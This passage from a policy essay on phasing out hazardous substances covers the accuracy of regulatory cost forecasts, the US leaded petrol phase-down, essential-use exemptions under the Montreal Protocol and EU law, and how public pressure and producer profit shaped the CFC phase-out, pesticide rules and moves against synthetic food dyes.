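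The third cause of lower costs than forecast is reduced compliance, which leaves the public with less protection. Spending on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Exemptions can have a similar effect. EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost about $70 million in its first year through lower peanut yields. It then gave peanut farmers in several southern states emergency permission to use another weedkiller, paraquat, which was cheaper and saved them about $400,000 a year. However, this increased the use of paraquat, which has its own harmful effects on the environment.

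Cost forecasts can also be too low when a substitute performs badly. EPA correctly predicted which insecticides farmers would use after it banned aldicarb, but the substitutes were much less effective than it had expected. The ban cost more than forecast, and EPA allowed aldicarb again in some places.

The evidence that regulators overestimate costs is weaker for ordinary bans. Eight of the 25 rules used prices or tradable permits, which let firms choose the cheapest way to comply, and regulators overestimated the cost per unit for seven of those eight. For the remaining rules, and for EPA and OSHA rules in general, they underestimated cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. A government should therefore not assume that a phase-out with fixed dates will cost less than forecast.

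Later research has clarified why actual costs differ from predictions, but not by how much overall. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA had expected. Only a few of the studies supported any conclusion about total cost, and half concerned power plants, which publish unusually detailed data. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide what to measure, and how to collect the data, when they adopt a rule.

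### Leaded petrol

The US phase-down of lead in petrol is the best-known case of a cost-benefit analysis that led to a stricter rule. EPA had limited lead since 1973, partly because it damages the catalytic converters that clean car exhaust. By 1984 the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In early 1985 EPA adopted a rule that lowered it to 0.50 grams from July 1985 and 0.10 grams from January 1986, a total cut of more than 90%.

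*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated the cost of the rule with a computer model of the American refining industry. The model calculated the lowest cost of producing the petrol that drivers would need under the old limit and under the new one, and the difference was the cost of the rule. Refiners could replace the lost octane by processing the petrol further or by adding alcohols or a manganese compound, all of which cost more than lead.

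The table gives their estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

| Effect of the rule | $ million |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special teaching | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure and related disease | 5,897 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Schwartz and colleagues based the figure for children on the 172,000 they expected the rule to keep below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors recommended follow-up. They valued each case at $3,500, of which $900 was for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching. The total was almost certainly too low, because it left out any lasting damage to a child's intelligence and any benefit to children who were already below 25 micrograms.

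The estimate for blood pressure was much less certain. Most of it came from 5,160 avoided deaths among white men aged 40 to 59, valued at $1 million each. The studies behind it were so new that EPA did not rely on them in setting the limit. Without that estimate, the rule still had a net benefit of $1.3 billion. Drivers would save $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, so the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless to people. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, but drivers paid for those repairs later and separately from the fuel.

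The lead analysis valued each death at $1 million, while the asbestos decisions four years later implied a value about fifty times higher, before adjusting for inflation. The case for removing lead was strong enough to hold even at the lower value. According to Clark, the lead analysis increased the expected net benefits of regulation by $6.7 billion, while the 15 analyses that EPA prepared between 1981 and 1986 cost about $10 million in total.

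In 1985, EPA limited lead in gasoline to 0.10 grams per gallon instead of banning it, because some older engines, especially in farm machinery, needed lead to protect their valve seats from wear. *Air Pollution* (1986), by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, reports that EPA concluded these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon. The limit therefore removed most of the lead while leaving enough for the engines that depended on it.

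Tradable credits reduced the cost further. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to another refinery or save it for later. For example, a refinery making 100 million gallons of leaded petrol under the limit of 0.50 grams per gallon could use 50 million grams of lead. If it used only 40 million, it could sell or save the other 10 million. Under the 1986 limit of 0.10 grams per gallon, it could use 10 million grams for the same output, so the saved credits would let it use twice as much while it finished installing new equipment. The industry's total use over the three years stayed within the amount the rule allowed.

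Schwartz and colleagues expected banking to save about $200 million between 1985 and 1987. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) concluded that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without them, and that banking sped up the phase-down. Trading also helped small refineries that could not afford new equipment, according to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets* (Kerr and Maré, 1998) found that refineries generally traded efficiently, though less often where finding a partner and agreeing a deal was likely to be expensive.

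Nobody has calculated the actual cost of the whole phase-down. Harrington and colleagues judged the cost forecast accurate or possibly too high, because refiners cut lead faster than EPA expected and the price gap between leaded and unleaded petrol narrowed as predicted. But oil prices collapsed soon after the rule took effect, so the rule's effect on fuel prices is very hard to isolate.

The evidence of the benefit is better. In the late 1970s, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood rose and fell with the amount in petrol, even from season to season, and petrol accounted for about half of the lead in their blood, according to statistical studies. The average in national surveys fell by 78%, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991. If petrol accounted for only half of the original lead, other changes must have contributed, such as the removal of lead solder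 from food cans.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, almost half a century after the first American limits. The UN Environment Programme announced the end of worldwide sales the following month. Small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

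## Exemptions for essential uses

Most phase-outs leave some uses that have no adequate substitute yet, such as leaded fuel in small aircraft. The fifth premise is that extra time or exemptions can accommodate these uses. An exemption has to protect people who depend on the component without letting everyone else keep using it. The best-known way to do this is to exempt only "essential" uses.

### Where the test came from

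*The Concept of Essential Use* (Garnett and Van Calster, 2021) traces the idea to 1978, when the US government banned "non-essential" aerosol sprays because of their CFC propellants. The ban affected products with sales of nearly $3 billion. Canada and several Nordic countries took similar action.

In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward their deadlines for ozone-depleting chemicals and needed a rule for the uses that could not meet them. Some delegates argued that air conditioning might be essential in one place and a luxury in another, and that people would have to give up luxury, and even comfort, that damaged the environment. The rule that the parties adopted is the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use is essential only if it meets both criteria:

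- **Necessity:** it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual aspects.
- **Lack of alternatives:** no available alternative is technically and economically feasible and also acceptable for health and the environment.

Even then, the parties may allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

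The European Commission's 2024 communication on essential uses has the same two-part structure. It applies to the "most harmful" substances, which include carcinogens, hormone disruptors and toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The Montreal criteria came with no further definitions, so the European Commission wrote its own. They show what each word excludes:

- *Use* excludes claims about a whole substance, product or industry. A chemical may be essential in a lamp for surgery but not in a lamp at home, or in an aircraft engine but not in the cabin carpet.
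- *Necessary* normally excludes functions that provide only convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury. It also excludes a substance that the product does not need in order to work.
- *Critical* excludes services that people could lose without significant disruption to public safety or other dramatic consequences. Energy supply, water treatment and defence can qualify, but only for uses directly linked to them.
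- *Society* excludes the needs of a single company or consumer.
- *No acceptable alternatives* excludes uses for which something safer performs well enough for society.

Because a use has to meet both criteria, officials can start with the easier one and stop if the use fails it. For example, they do not need to look for a substitute for a purely decorative coating.

The 2024 list covers scientific research and cultural heritage, but it limits heritage to conservation work that does not expose children or other vulnerable people. This is narrower than the "cultural and intellectual aspects" in the Montreal text.

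The 2024 criteria still need a law to give them effect. The obvious candidate was REACH, which still has no general essential-use test and which the European Commission promised in 2020 to revise. An internal review board rejected a first draft of the revision in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) confirms that the Commission will not pursue the revision during its current term. The Commission plans instead to amend the technical annexes, which does not require a vote by the European Parliament.

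### The Montreal procedure

An exemption under the Montreal Protocol takes four steps:

1. **Nomination.** A government, not a company, asks for the exemption. At first it had to do so nine months before the parties met, or six months for halons, which are firefighting chemicals. The parties changed the deadline in 1993 to 1 January each year, according to the Federal Register (1994).
2. **Technical review.** The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, checks the nomination against the criteria. It recommends a quantity and duration, and advises on emission controls, existing stocks and the steps needed to bring in a substitute.
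3. **Decision.** A working group of governments considers the panel's report, and the full meeting of the parties then decides.
4. **Expiry.** The permission covers a stated quantity for a stated period. A government that wants more has to apply again, and the panel also reports which earlier uses no longer qualify.

Under the procedure, experts can assess whether a substitute works, but governments are responsible for deciding whether a use matters enough to continue. A use ends by default, without a new vote by the parties.

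### CFCs in asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant to spray a fixed amount of medicine into the lungs. Until the 1990s, that propellant was a CFC. Richer countries ended CFC production for most purposes at the start of 1996 but exempted inhalers. Treating asthma was necessary for health, so the exemption depended on whether a substitute existed.

HFC propellants looked promising, but to use them manufacturers had to reformulate the medicines, redesign valves and seals, and run clinical trials. The FDA approved the first HFC version of albuterol, the most common reliever medicine, in 1996. The CFC version remained legal to sell until the end of 2008.

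The FDA used those twelve years to establish more than chemical equivalence. Under rules it issued in 2002, it could end the exemption for a medicine only if:

- CFC-free products with the same active ingredient were on sale, for the same condition and about as convenient to use;
- manufacturers could supply enough of them;
- there was adequate evidence from patients using them after approval;
- they and other available products adequately served the patients who needed the old inhaler.

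The FDA required at least two replacements for a medicine sold in several CFC versions, so that patients would not depend on a single product. These conditions also let the FDA end the exemption one medicine at a time, without waiting for the hardest to reformulate.

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, so their inhaler exemptions started later. In 2013 the parties were still considering requests for CFCs to make inhalers in 2014. The exemption was slow to end, but this gave regulators time to check that patients could breathe just as well with the new inhalers.

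### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that depletes the ozone layer. Growers have used it to kill pests, weeds and diseases in soil before planting, and others have used it to fumigate buildings and stored food. Except for "critical" uses, richer countries were due to stop using it on 1 January 2005 and developing countries ten years later.

The critical-use test, which the parties adopted in 1997 as Decision IX/6, is weaker than the essential-use test. The applying government must show that losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption", but the use need not be necessary for health or safety. Both tests ask whether alternatives are technically and economically feasible, but under the critical-use test they must also be available to the particular user and suit the crop and local conditions. A strawberry grower could therefore qualify by showing that the alternatives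 were unprofitable on a particular kind of farm. According to Down To Earth (2004), industrialised countries obtained their early exemptions on the ground that no substitute was economically viable.

The table gives the quantities governments requested and the quantities the parties granted. Most of the figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024). The figure for the quantity granted in 2025 comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

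| Year of use | Requested, tonnes | Granted, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | about 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The increase in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and began to need exemptions. In the first ten years after the original deadline, the parties allowed about 59,000 tonnes in total.

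Still, nominations fell from more than 140 for 2005 to one for 2025, for a strawberry nursery in Prince Edward Island, Canada. The panel's methyl bromide committee recommended less than a government had requested when it found that alternatives were feasible, or when the government had not shown that they weren't. If the committee lacked the information to judge, it could ask for more first. It sometimes recommended a temporary allowance to give users time to switch.

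The figures probably make the switch to alternatives look faster than it was, because some users could use old stocks without a new exemption. Governments that do not apply for exemptions do not have to report their stocks, which the committee thinks may total about 1,000 tonnes.

An exemption that is reviewed and renewed each year can still become routine if the quantity does not have to fall. From 2011 to 2020, the Canadian nursery's exemption was 5.261 tonnes in every year but one. It then fell to 2.85 tonnes by 2025.

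The largest remaining use of methyl bromide is quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods such as timber and fruit. It has a separate exemption and does not have to meet the critical-use test. In 2024, 39 countries used about 8,000 tonnes for this purpose, roughly 2,800 times the Canadian nursery's allowance for 2025. This use may be harder to replace because importing countries often require such treatment. But its users also have less reason to look for alternatives, since they do not have to win a new exemption every year. The parties have exempted laboratory and analytical uses of most ozone-depleting chemicals indefinitely as well.

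### Classifying real uses

The Montreal parties dealt with relatively few chemicals, but EU officials would have to apply essential-use criteria to thousands of uses, many of them in the middle of long supply chains. Two studies have tested whether the information regulators already collect is good enough for this.

In *Identifying non-essential uses to phase out substances of very high concern*, Borchert, Figuière and Cousins examined 100 uses of 11 substances for which companies had sought authorisation under REACH. They chose applications that included a substitution plan, because these were likely to be the most detailed. They judged whether each use was necessary for health or safety or critical for society, following a consultancy's criteria that differ little from the 2024 criteria. They assumed no substitute was ready, so they did not test whether alternatives existed.

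| Result | Uses | Tonnes a year | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 55 | 1,132 | Detergents for making diagnostic tests and vaccines |
| Non-essential | 10 | 950 | Chrome plating for decorative car parts |
| Could not classify | 35 | 7,685 | Chrome plating for both bathroom taps and perfume caps |

Among the clear cases, two detergents accounted for 48 of the 55 essential uses, mostly in medicine. Eight of the ten non-essential uses involved using chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, to plate car parts such as grilles and brand labels. The other two involved dyeing textiles, mainly wool, in black and other dark colours.

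Borchert and colleagues could not classify the uses that made up 79% of the tonnage. Many applications combined uses with different purposes. Chrome plating on a tap keeps nickel out of drinking water and makes the tap shiny. The same application might cover gear lever knobs and furniture, and a supplier of plating chemicals may not know what all its customers make. Chrome-plated steel for cans protects food but also holds paint.

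In other cases the problem was the wording of the criteria. Chromium-plated cylinders print newspapers, medicine packs, gift wrap and wallpaper. Printing newspapers might count as critical communication, but it was unclear how badly society would suffer without the plating. The same was true of chainsaw cutters, which forestry workers need, though perhaps not with a chromium coating.

Some of the 55 essential uses might fail a full assessment. For example, Borchert and colleagues accepted the use of chromates to inhibit corrosion in gas absorption heat pumps because the pumps reduce carbon dioxide emissions. But an assessor who compared ways of heating a home might find that an electric heat pump is an acceptable alternative.

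Figuière, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Requirements for Implementing the "Essential-Use" Concept in Chemical Legislation*, were more optimistic. They first looked at the reasons expert committees gave for past exemptions. Under the Stockholm Convention, the UN treaty on persistent pollutants, the committee recommended 48 exemptions, citing a lack of alternatives for 28, health or safety for 6, and the functioning of society for none. For EU restrictions, the committee on costs and benefits recommended 184 exemptions. It said for only 9 of them that the product needed the substance, that the use was necessary for health, safety or society, and that no suitable alternative existed. For 118 it mentioned none of these, usually because the exemption dealt with practical matters such as enforcement or overlap with another law.

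They then applied the 2024 criteria to the EU's restriction on microplastics, small plastic particles that manufacturers add to products, and could classify 19 of 23 uses. Controlled-release fertilisers, coated seeds and diagnostic devices were essential, but cosmetics and long-lasting fragrance in detergents were not. The function of microplastics in medical devices was not clear enough from the official file. The category "paints and coatings" was too broad to judge for necessity because it ranged from road markings to decorative paint.

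Figuière and colleagues concluded that regulators would not need drastically different data, but their results support this only in part. The committees had considered each part of the test at some point, but seldom all of it for the same use. The microplastics file also described the hazards of possible alternatives only briefly at most, so regulators could not tell from it whether the alternatives were safer. The study of 100 REACH uses is a harder test of that conclusion because its applications came from companies, including suppliers far from the final product. Figuière and Cousins worked on both studies, and Cousins had earlier proposed an essential-use test for PFAS, so the finding that a high share of tonnage was unclassifiable did not come from opponents of the idea.

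### Objections and the design of exemptions

The most common objection is that officials should not decide what society needs. Garnett and Van Calster point out that no calculation can establish whether a non-stick frying pan is essential, so regulators must use judgement. But cost-benefit analysis also requires judgement. EPA's asbestos decisions implied a value for each cancer case avoided, and nobody had voted for that value. A published list of needs at least lets the public see what officials are weighing. The objection is weak for car badges but much stronger for printing cylinders, where two careful assessors could easily disagree.

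Essential-use tests can also leave out how much harm a use does. In the decorative plating cases, the finished part no longer contains the carcinogenic form of chromium, so the danger is mainly to workers. If a factory protected them completely, a ban would prevent no harm and would still take away something customers like. REACH already allows for this through its separate route for adequately controlled risks. Exempting only essential uses makes more sense for persistent chemicals, because their small releases add up.

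Exemptions may weaken the incentive to innovate, because a company that can keep using the old substance has less reason to pay for a new one. They can also penalise competitors that have already switched. Under the Stockholm Convention, the expert committee recommended no exemption for PFOA in certain medical textiles, water filters and photographic coatings, because manufacturers were already phasing it out. Governments granted temporary exemptions anyway, after some argued that their own manufacturers had no alternative. The 2024 EU criteria would make such exemptions harder to get, since assessors look at the whole market.

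Expiry dates and substitution plans are meant to restore the incentive to substitute. Authorisation periods averaged 10.7 years in the REACH applications that Borchert and colleagues studied. A period that long may be reasonable for a medicine that needs new clinical trials, but it gives a company that could change its process in three years little reason to hurry. A substitution plan is also weak if missing a milestone has no consequence. The Canadian methyl bromide exemption suggests also reducing the permitted quantity each year unless the user can explain why that is impossible.

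Assessing thousands of uses takes years, so delay is a problem even before an exemption starts. It would help to reject plainly non-essential uses early and to make applicants prove that their uses are essential, although regulators have not always required this proof. When the EU withdrew the insecticide aldicarb in 2003, it let some countries continue certain "essential" uses. As far as Garnett and Van Calster could find, the producer never had to submit a report showing why those uses were essential.

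So much of the tonnage cannot be classified that the rule for unclear cases may matter more than the criteria. Applicants benefit from describing their uses vaguely if unclear uses keep their exemption. Removing the exemption would give them a reason to find out what their customers make, but it could stop the plating of both drinking-water taps and perfume caps.

The European Commission has tried to avoid this choice by authorising only part of a use. For 20 uses of chromates, it excluded any part that did not need the chemical's key function. But in the lead chromates case, EU judges held that officials could not authorise a use first and collect proof of need afterwards. A partial exemption would be less open to legal challenge and easier to enforce if it named the products it covered, such as taps for drinking water.

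## Public pressure and the interests of producers

The five premises can justify a phase-out, but they do not explain why one happens. Scientists described the danger of CFCs in 1974, yet most countries kept using them until the late 1980s. Public pressure and producers' hopes of profit both helped end that use, although neither makes a component more dangerous or a substitute safer.

Public pressure can still be evidence of what people value. If millions of shoppers give up a product and hardly miss it, they will probably lose little from a ban. Their behaviour is poorer evidence about the hazard, because few of them can judge it.

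### The aerosol boycotts

When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory of ozone depletion, sprays such as deodorant and hairspray accounted for about half of the world's ozone-depleting emissions, weighted by the damage each gas does. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two chemists held a press conference and called for a boycott and a ban. One trade magazine suggested they were Soviet agents.

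DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity. It asked for two or three years to settle the science and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans.

In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and its competitors followed with hydrocarbon sprays, pumps and sticks. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that these decisions put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required labels on them. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. It is hard to say how much of this the boycotts caused, because companies faced the threat of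 regulation at the same time.

Switching away from CFC sprays was easy because the alternatives worked and cost less. But most European governments continued to allow them, and European manufacturers denied that alternatives existed while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. As late as 1987, cosmetic and household sprays made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Europe had the same substitutes as the United States, so weaker public pressure and regulation probably explain most of its delay.

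### The ozone hole and DuPont's reversal

The boycotts did little to reduce CFC use in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls to these uses, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist. The alliance had little to do, because the public lost interest once CFCs were gone from sprays. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, after an earlier prediction of 16%, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate.

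In May 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted the hole, and researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, but the image of a hole attracted attention that a gradual decline had not. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups called for a complete phase-out of CFCs within ten years.

That June, two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. One of them, Joe Steed, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. In September DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on production. It preferred a treaty to a purely American law, which would have left its European competitors free to expand as they had after 1978.

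Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would phase out CFCs completely. The parties then tightened the treaty twice in four years. The deadlines in the table come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* and Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), and the list of chemicals comes from Andersen and colleagues.

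| Meeting | Deadline for the main CFCs in richer countries | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998 | CFCs, halons |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | More CFCs, methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide |

The British and other scientists who measured the ozone layer did more than campaigners to change DuPont's position, but campaigners and the EPA made the measurements harder for the company to ignore. Broad public alarm does not seem to have been necessary. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern.

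### Whether the substitutes came first

Historians disagree about whether the treaty produced the substitutes or the substitutes made the treaty possible. The Rapid Transition Alliance, which collects examples of fast social change, writes that DuPont had developed alternatives by 1986 and supported a ban for that reason. According to Dialogue Earth's article, DuPont had already identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

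DuPont had no substitute to sell in 1986. When it called for a complete phase-out of CFCs in March 1988, its officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. HFC-134a still had to pass health and environmental tests. Another candidate, a solvent for electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

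The two accounts partly disagree because "available" refers to a different stage of development in each. Chemists had known many of the molecules since the 1930s, but manufacturers still had to find out whether they were toxic, make them cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment to use them. One candidate, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but it was too toxic for some uses and still did some damage to ozone.

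Dugoua tested the two explanations by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. She compared these counts with those for toxic air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. Patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier trend, gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

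Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that companies had therefore not been keeping earlier discoveries secret until they were sure of a market, since they would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Consumer pressure probably does not explain the rise, because she found that patents increased about as much for molecules with no use in consumer appliances.

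Her method cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the scientific findings of March 1988, which came only six months after the signing and made stricter rules likely. But DuPont's spending also followed the prospect of regulation. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, stopped when the threat of regulation receded, and started again in 1986. It committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. By early 1989 it expected to begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, much sooner than its officials had suggested the year before.

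On this evidence, promising molecules were known before the treaty, but companies did most of the work of turning them into usable products because they expected regulation. The early candidates still mattered, since governments might not have agreed even to a 50% cut if nobody had known where to look for replacements. Aerosols were different, because cheap substitute propellants were ready before the 1978 ban.

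### Profit and the companies that used CFCs

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont switched to supporting CFC regulation largely because it expected to profit. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the aerosol market collapsed and left American producers with too much capacity. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the expertise to make them. Customers would not buy the substitutes while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Buyers had little reason to resist, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

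DuPont's managers gave a different account. One told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but DuPont had worked out the commercial advantages two years earlier.

Profit alone does not explain when DuPont stopped resisting regulation. The company could have made the same calculation in 1981, when it abandoned its research on substitutes because it saw no market for them. By 1986, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation had made such a market likely. Profit therefore explains DuPont's change of position better than it explains why governments acted. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so a wrong decision would have put little of its income at risk.

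Falkner finds that companies that bought CFCs often chose substitutes the chemical industry did not want to sell. Electronics manufacturers had described CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, as essential, and US military contracts required it. After the treaty, companies such as AT&T and Nortel investigated other cleaning methods and ways to make cleaning unnecessary. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont had hoped to sell these customers a replacement chemical but instead lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

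Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to provide a substitute. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They first switched to HCFCs and later to HFCs, which created the climate problem described earlier.

Greenpeace promoted hydrocarbon refrigerants instead. In June 1992 it persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, an East German manufacturer close to bankruptcy, to build ten refrigerators that used them. Germany's larger manufacturers campaigned against the design, called Greenfreeze, and then adopted it when buyers wanted it. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigeration. They gained little of the North American market, where safety rules effectively kept them out and manufacturers had already invested in HFCs. Large commercial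 systems everywhere still mainly used HCFCs and HFCs.

Greenpeace's campaign created demand for hydrocarbon refrigerators, but the refrigerators also kept food cold. The German market is therefore good evidence that hydrocarbons could replace HFCs in household refrigerators. It provides little evidence about large commercial systems, which need much more refrigerant.

The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear, because Maxwell and Briscoe explain why the dominant producer came to support a treaty, while Falkner explains why the phase-out then went much faster in some industries than in others. Neither treats profit as a sufficient explanation. Even DuPont did not get all it wanted, because Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and in 1990 limited the HCFCs that DuPont had planned to sell.

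### Comments on pesticide decisions

The history of CFCs is a single case, so it cannot show how much pressure usually matters. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) measured the effect of pressure across the 245 EPA decisions on cancer-causing pesticides described in the section on cost.

Before making a final decision, the EPA published a proposal and invited comments. Cropper and colleagues recorded whether at least one environmental group, growers' organisation or academic had commented. They added this to a probit model that already included the estimated cancer risks, the harm to reproduction and marine life, and farmers' losses in the first year after a ban. The model covers 242 of the 245 decisions because the other three had no record of comments.

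The researchers give the size of each effect in Resources' *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*.

| Who commented | Share of decisions | Change in the probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 49% | +49 percentage points |
| Growers' organisations | 10% | −27 percentage points |
| Academics | 28% | −19 percentage points |

The academics appear to have commented mostly on behalf of growers or manufacturers. An extra $1 million in farmers' losses lowered the probability of a ban by about one percentage point. Risk and cost still affected the EPA's decisions when the model included comments, so pressure influenced the agency but did not replace its analysis.

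These figures probably overstate what a comment achieves by itself. Environmental groups were more likely to comment when a pesticide endangered marine life, and growers when a ban would be expensive. Some of the apparent effect of their comments may therefore come from facts that the model measures badly. Environmental groups may also have influenced the EPA before it published its proposal. Cropper and colleagues could not measure the influence of pesticide manufacturers, because the manufacturers commented on nearly every decision.

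The EPA's leadership also affected who commented. Environmental groups commented on none of the 75 decisions proposed while Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee, ran the agency, possibly because they expected to be ignored. Growers submitted half of all their comments during her two years there. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people feel.

A later paper, *Pesticide Regulation and the Rule-making Process* by Cropper, Evans and Ducla-Soares, found that the EPA dropped 45 of its 116 proposed bans after the comment period. The paper first applied the weights that the EPA had given to risk and cost in its proposals to the agency's updated figures. This predicted only 63% of the final decisions. Adding the comments raised this to 79%, and letting the weights change as well raised it to 93%. Between proposal and final decision, the value the EPA implicitly placed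 on avoiding one cancer case among workers who apply pesticides fell from $72 million to $35 million.

This suggests that the EPA gave more weight to cost after hearing from the people who would bear it. That can be legitimate, because how much to spend on preventing a cancer case is partly a value judgment. The researchers found no sign that the EPA had changed its risk estimates to suit a decision, which would have been illegitimate.

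### Synthetic food dyes

American officials and the public have pressed for the removal of synthetic food dyes while the evidence of harm is still disputed. In April 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the FDA announced a plan to phase out all petroleum-based dyes. Officials said the dyes have no nutritional value and may harm health, and cited concerns about obesity, diabetes, depression and ADHD in children. The *Synthetic Dyes Corporate Commitment Tracker*, from the consumer group CSPI, makes the narrower but firmer claim that the dyes are known to cause behavioural problems in some children.

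The FDA has not made a legal finding that the six most common dyes are unsafe. Van Laack (2026) explains in *FDA's Latest Nudge to Phase Out Petroleum-Derived Color Additives* that withdrawing their approval would require evidence that they are unsafe and a slow rulemaking, so officials have encouraged companies to remove them voluntarily. The table, based on FDA's *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes*, shows the position in late November 2026.

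| Dye | FDA's action | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Red No. 3 | Revoked approval in January 2025, before the campaign | Yes, from 15 January 2027 |
| Orange B | Revoked approval | Yes |
| Citrus Red No. 2 | Proposed to revoke approval | Not yet |
| Red No. 40, Yellow Nos. 5 and 6, Blue Nos. 1 and 2, Green No. 3 | Asked companies to stop using them by the end of 2027 | No |

The original target for the voluntary removals was the end of 2026, and Kennedy had no formal agreements with food manufacturers when he announced the plan (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Manufacturers had their own reasons to cooperate. Thirty states had introduced bills or passed laws on the dyes, and Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that industry had asked for clarity (Hollon, in *FDA outlines six measures to phase out synthetic dyes*). A company facing several different rules may prefer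 a single one, as DuPont did in 1986. Customers were also uneasy. In a Consumer Reports poll from March 2026, 72% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the dyes and 66% supported a mandatory phase-out, according to MarketScale's *FDA Slows Synthetic Dye Phase-Out*.

The FDA's list of food-dye pledges had 32 entries in late November 2026, with 12 marked complete. Early in the year, only 4 of 23 were marked complete, according to The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes*. Some of the completed pledges are substantial. Nestlé promised to remove the dyes from all its American food and drink, and Tyson Foods promised to remove them from its products. Others changed much less. PepsiCo completed a pledge by launching undyed Cheetos and Doritos, but planned to keep selling the dyed originals. Mars had promised only to offer some options without the dyes, and J.T.M. Food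 Group, a food manufacturer, is on the list because it does not use them.

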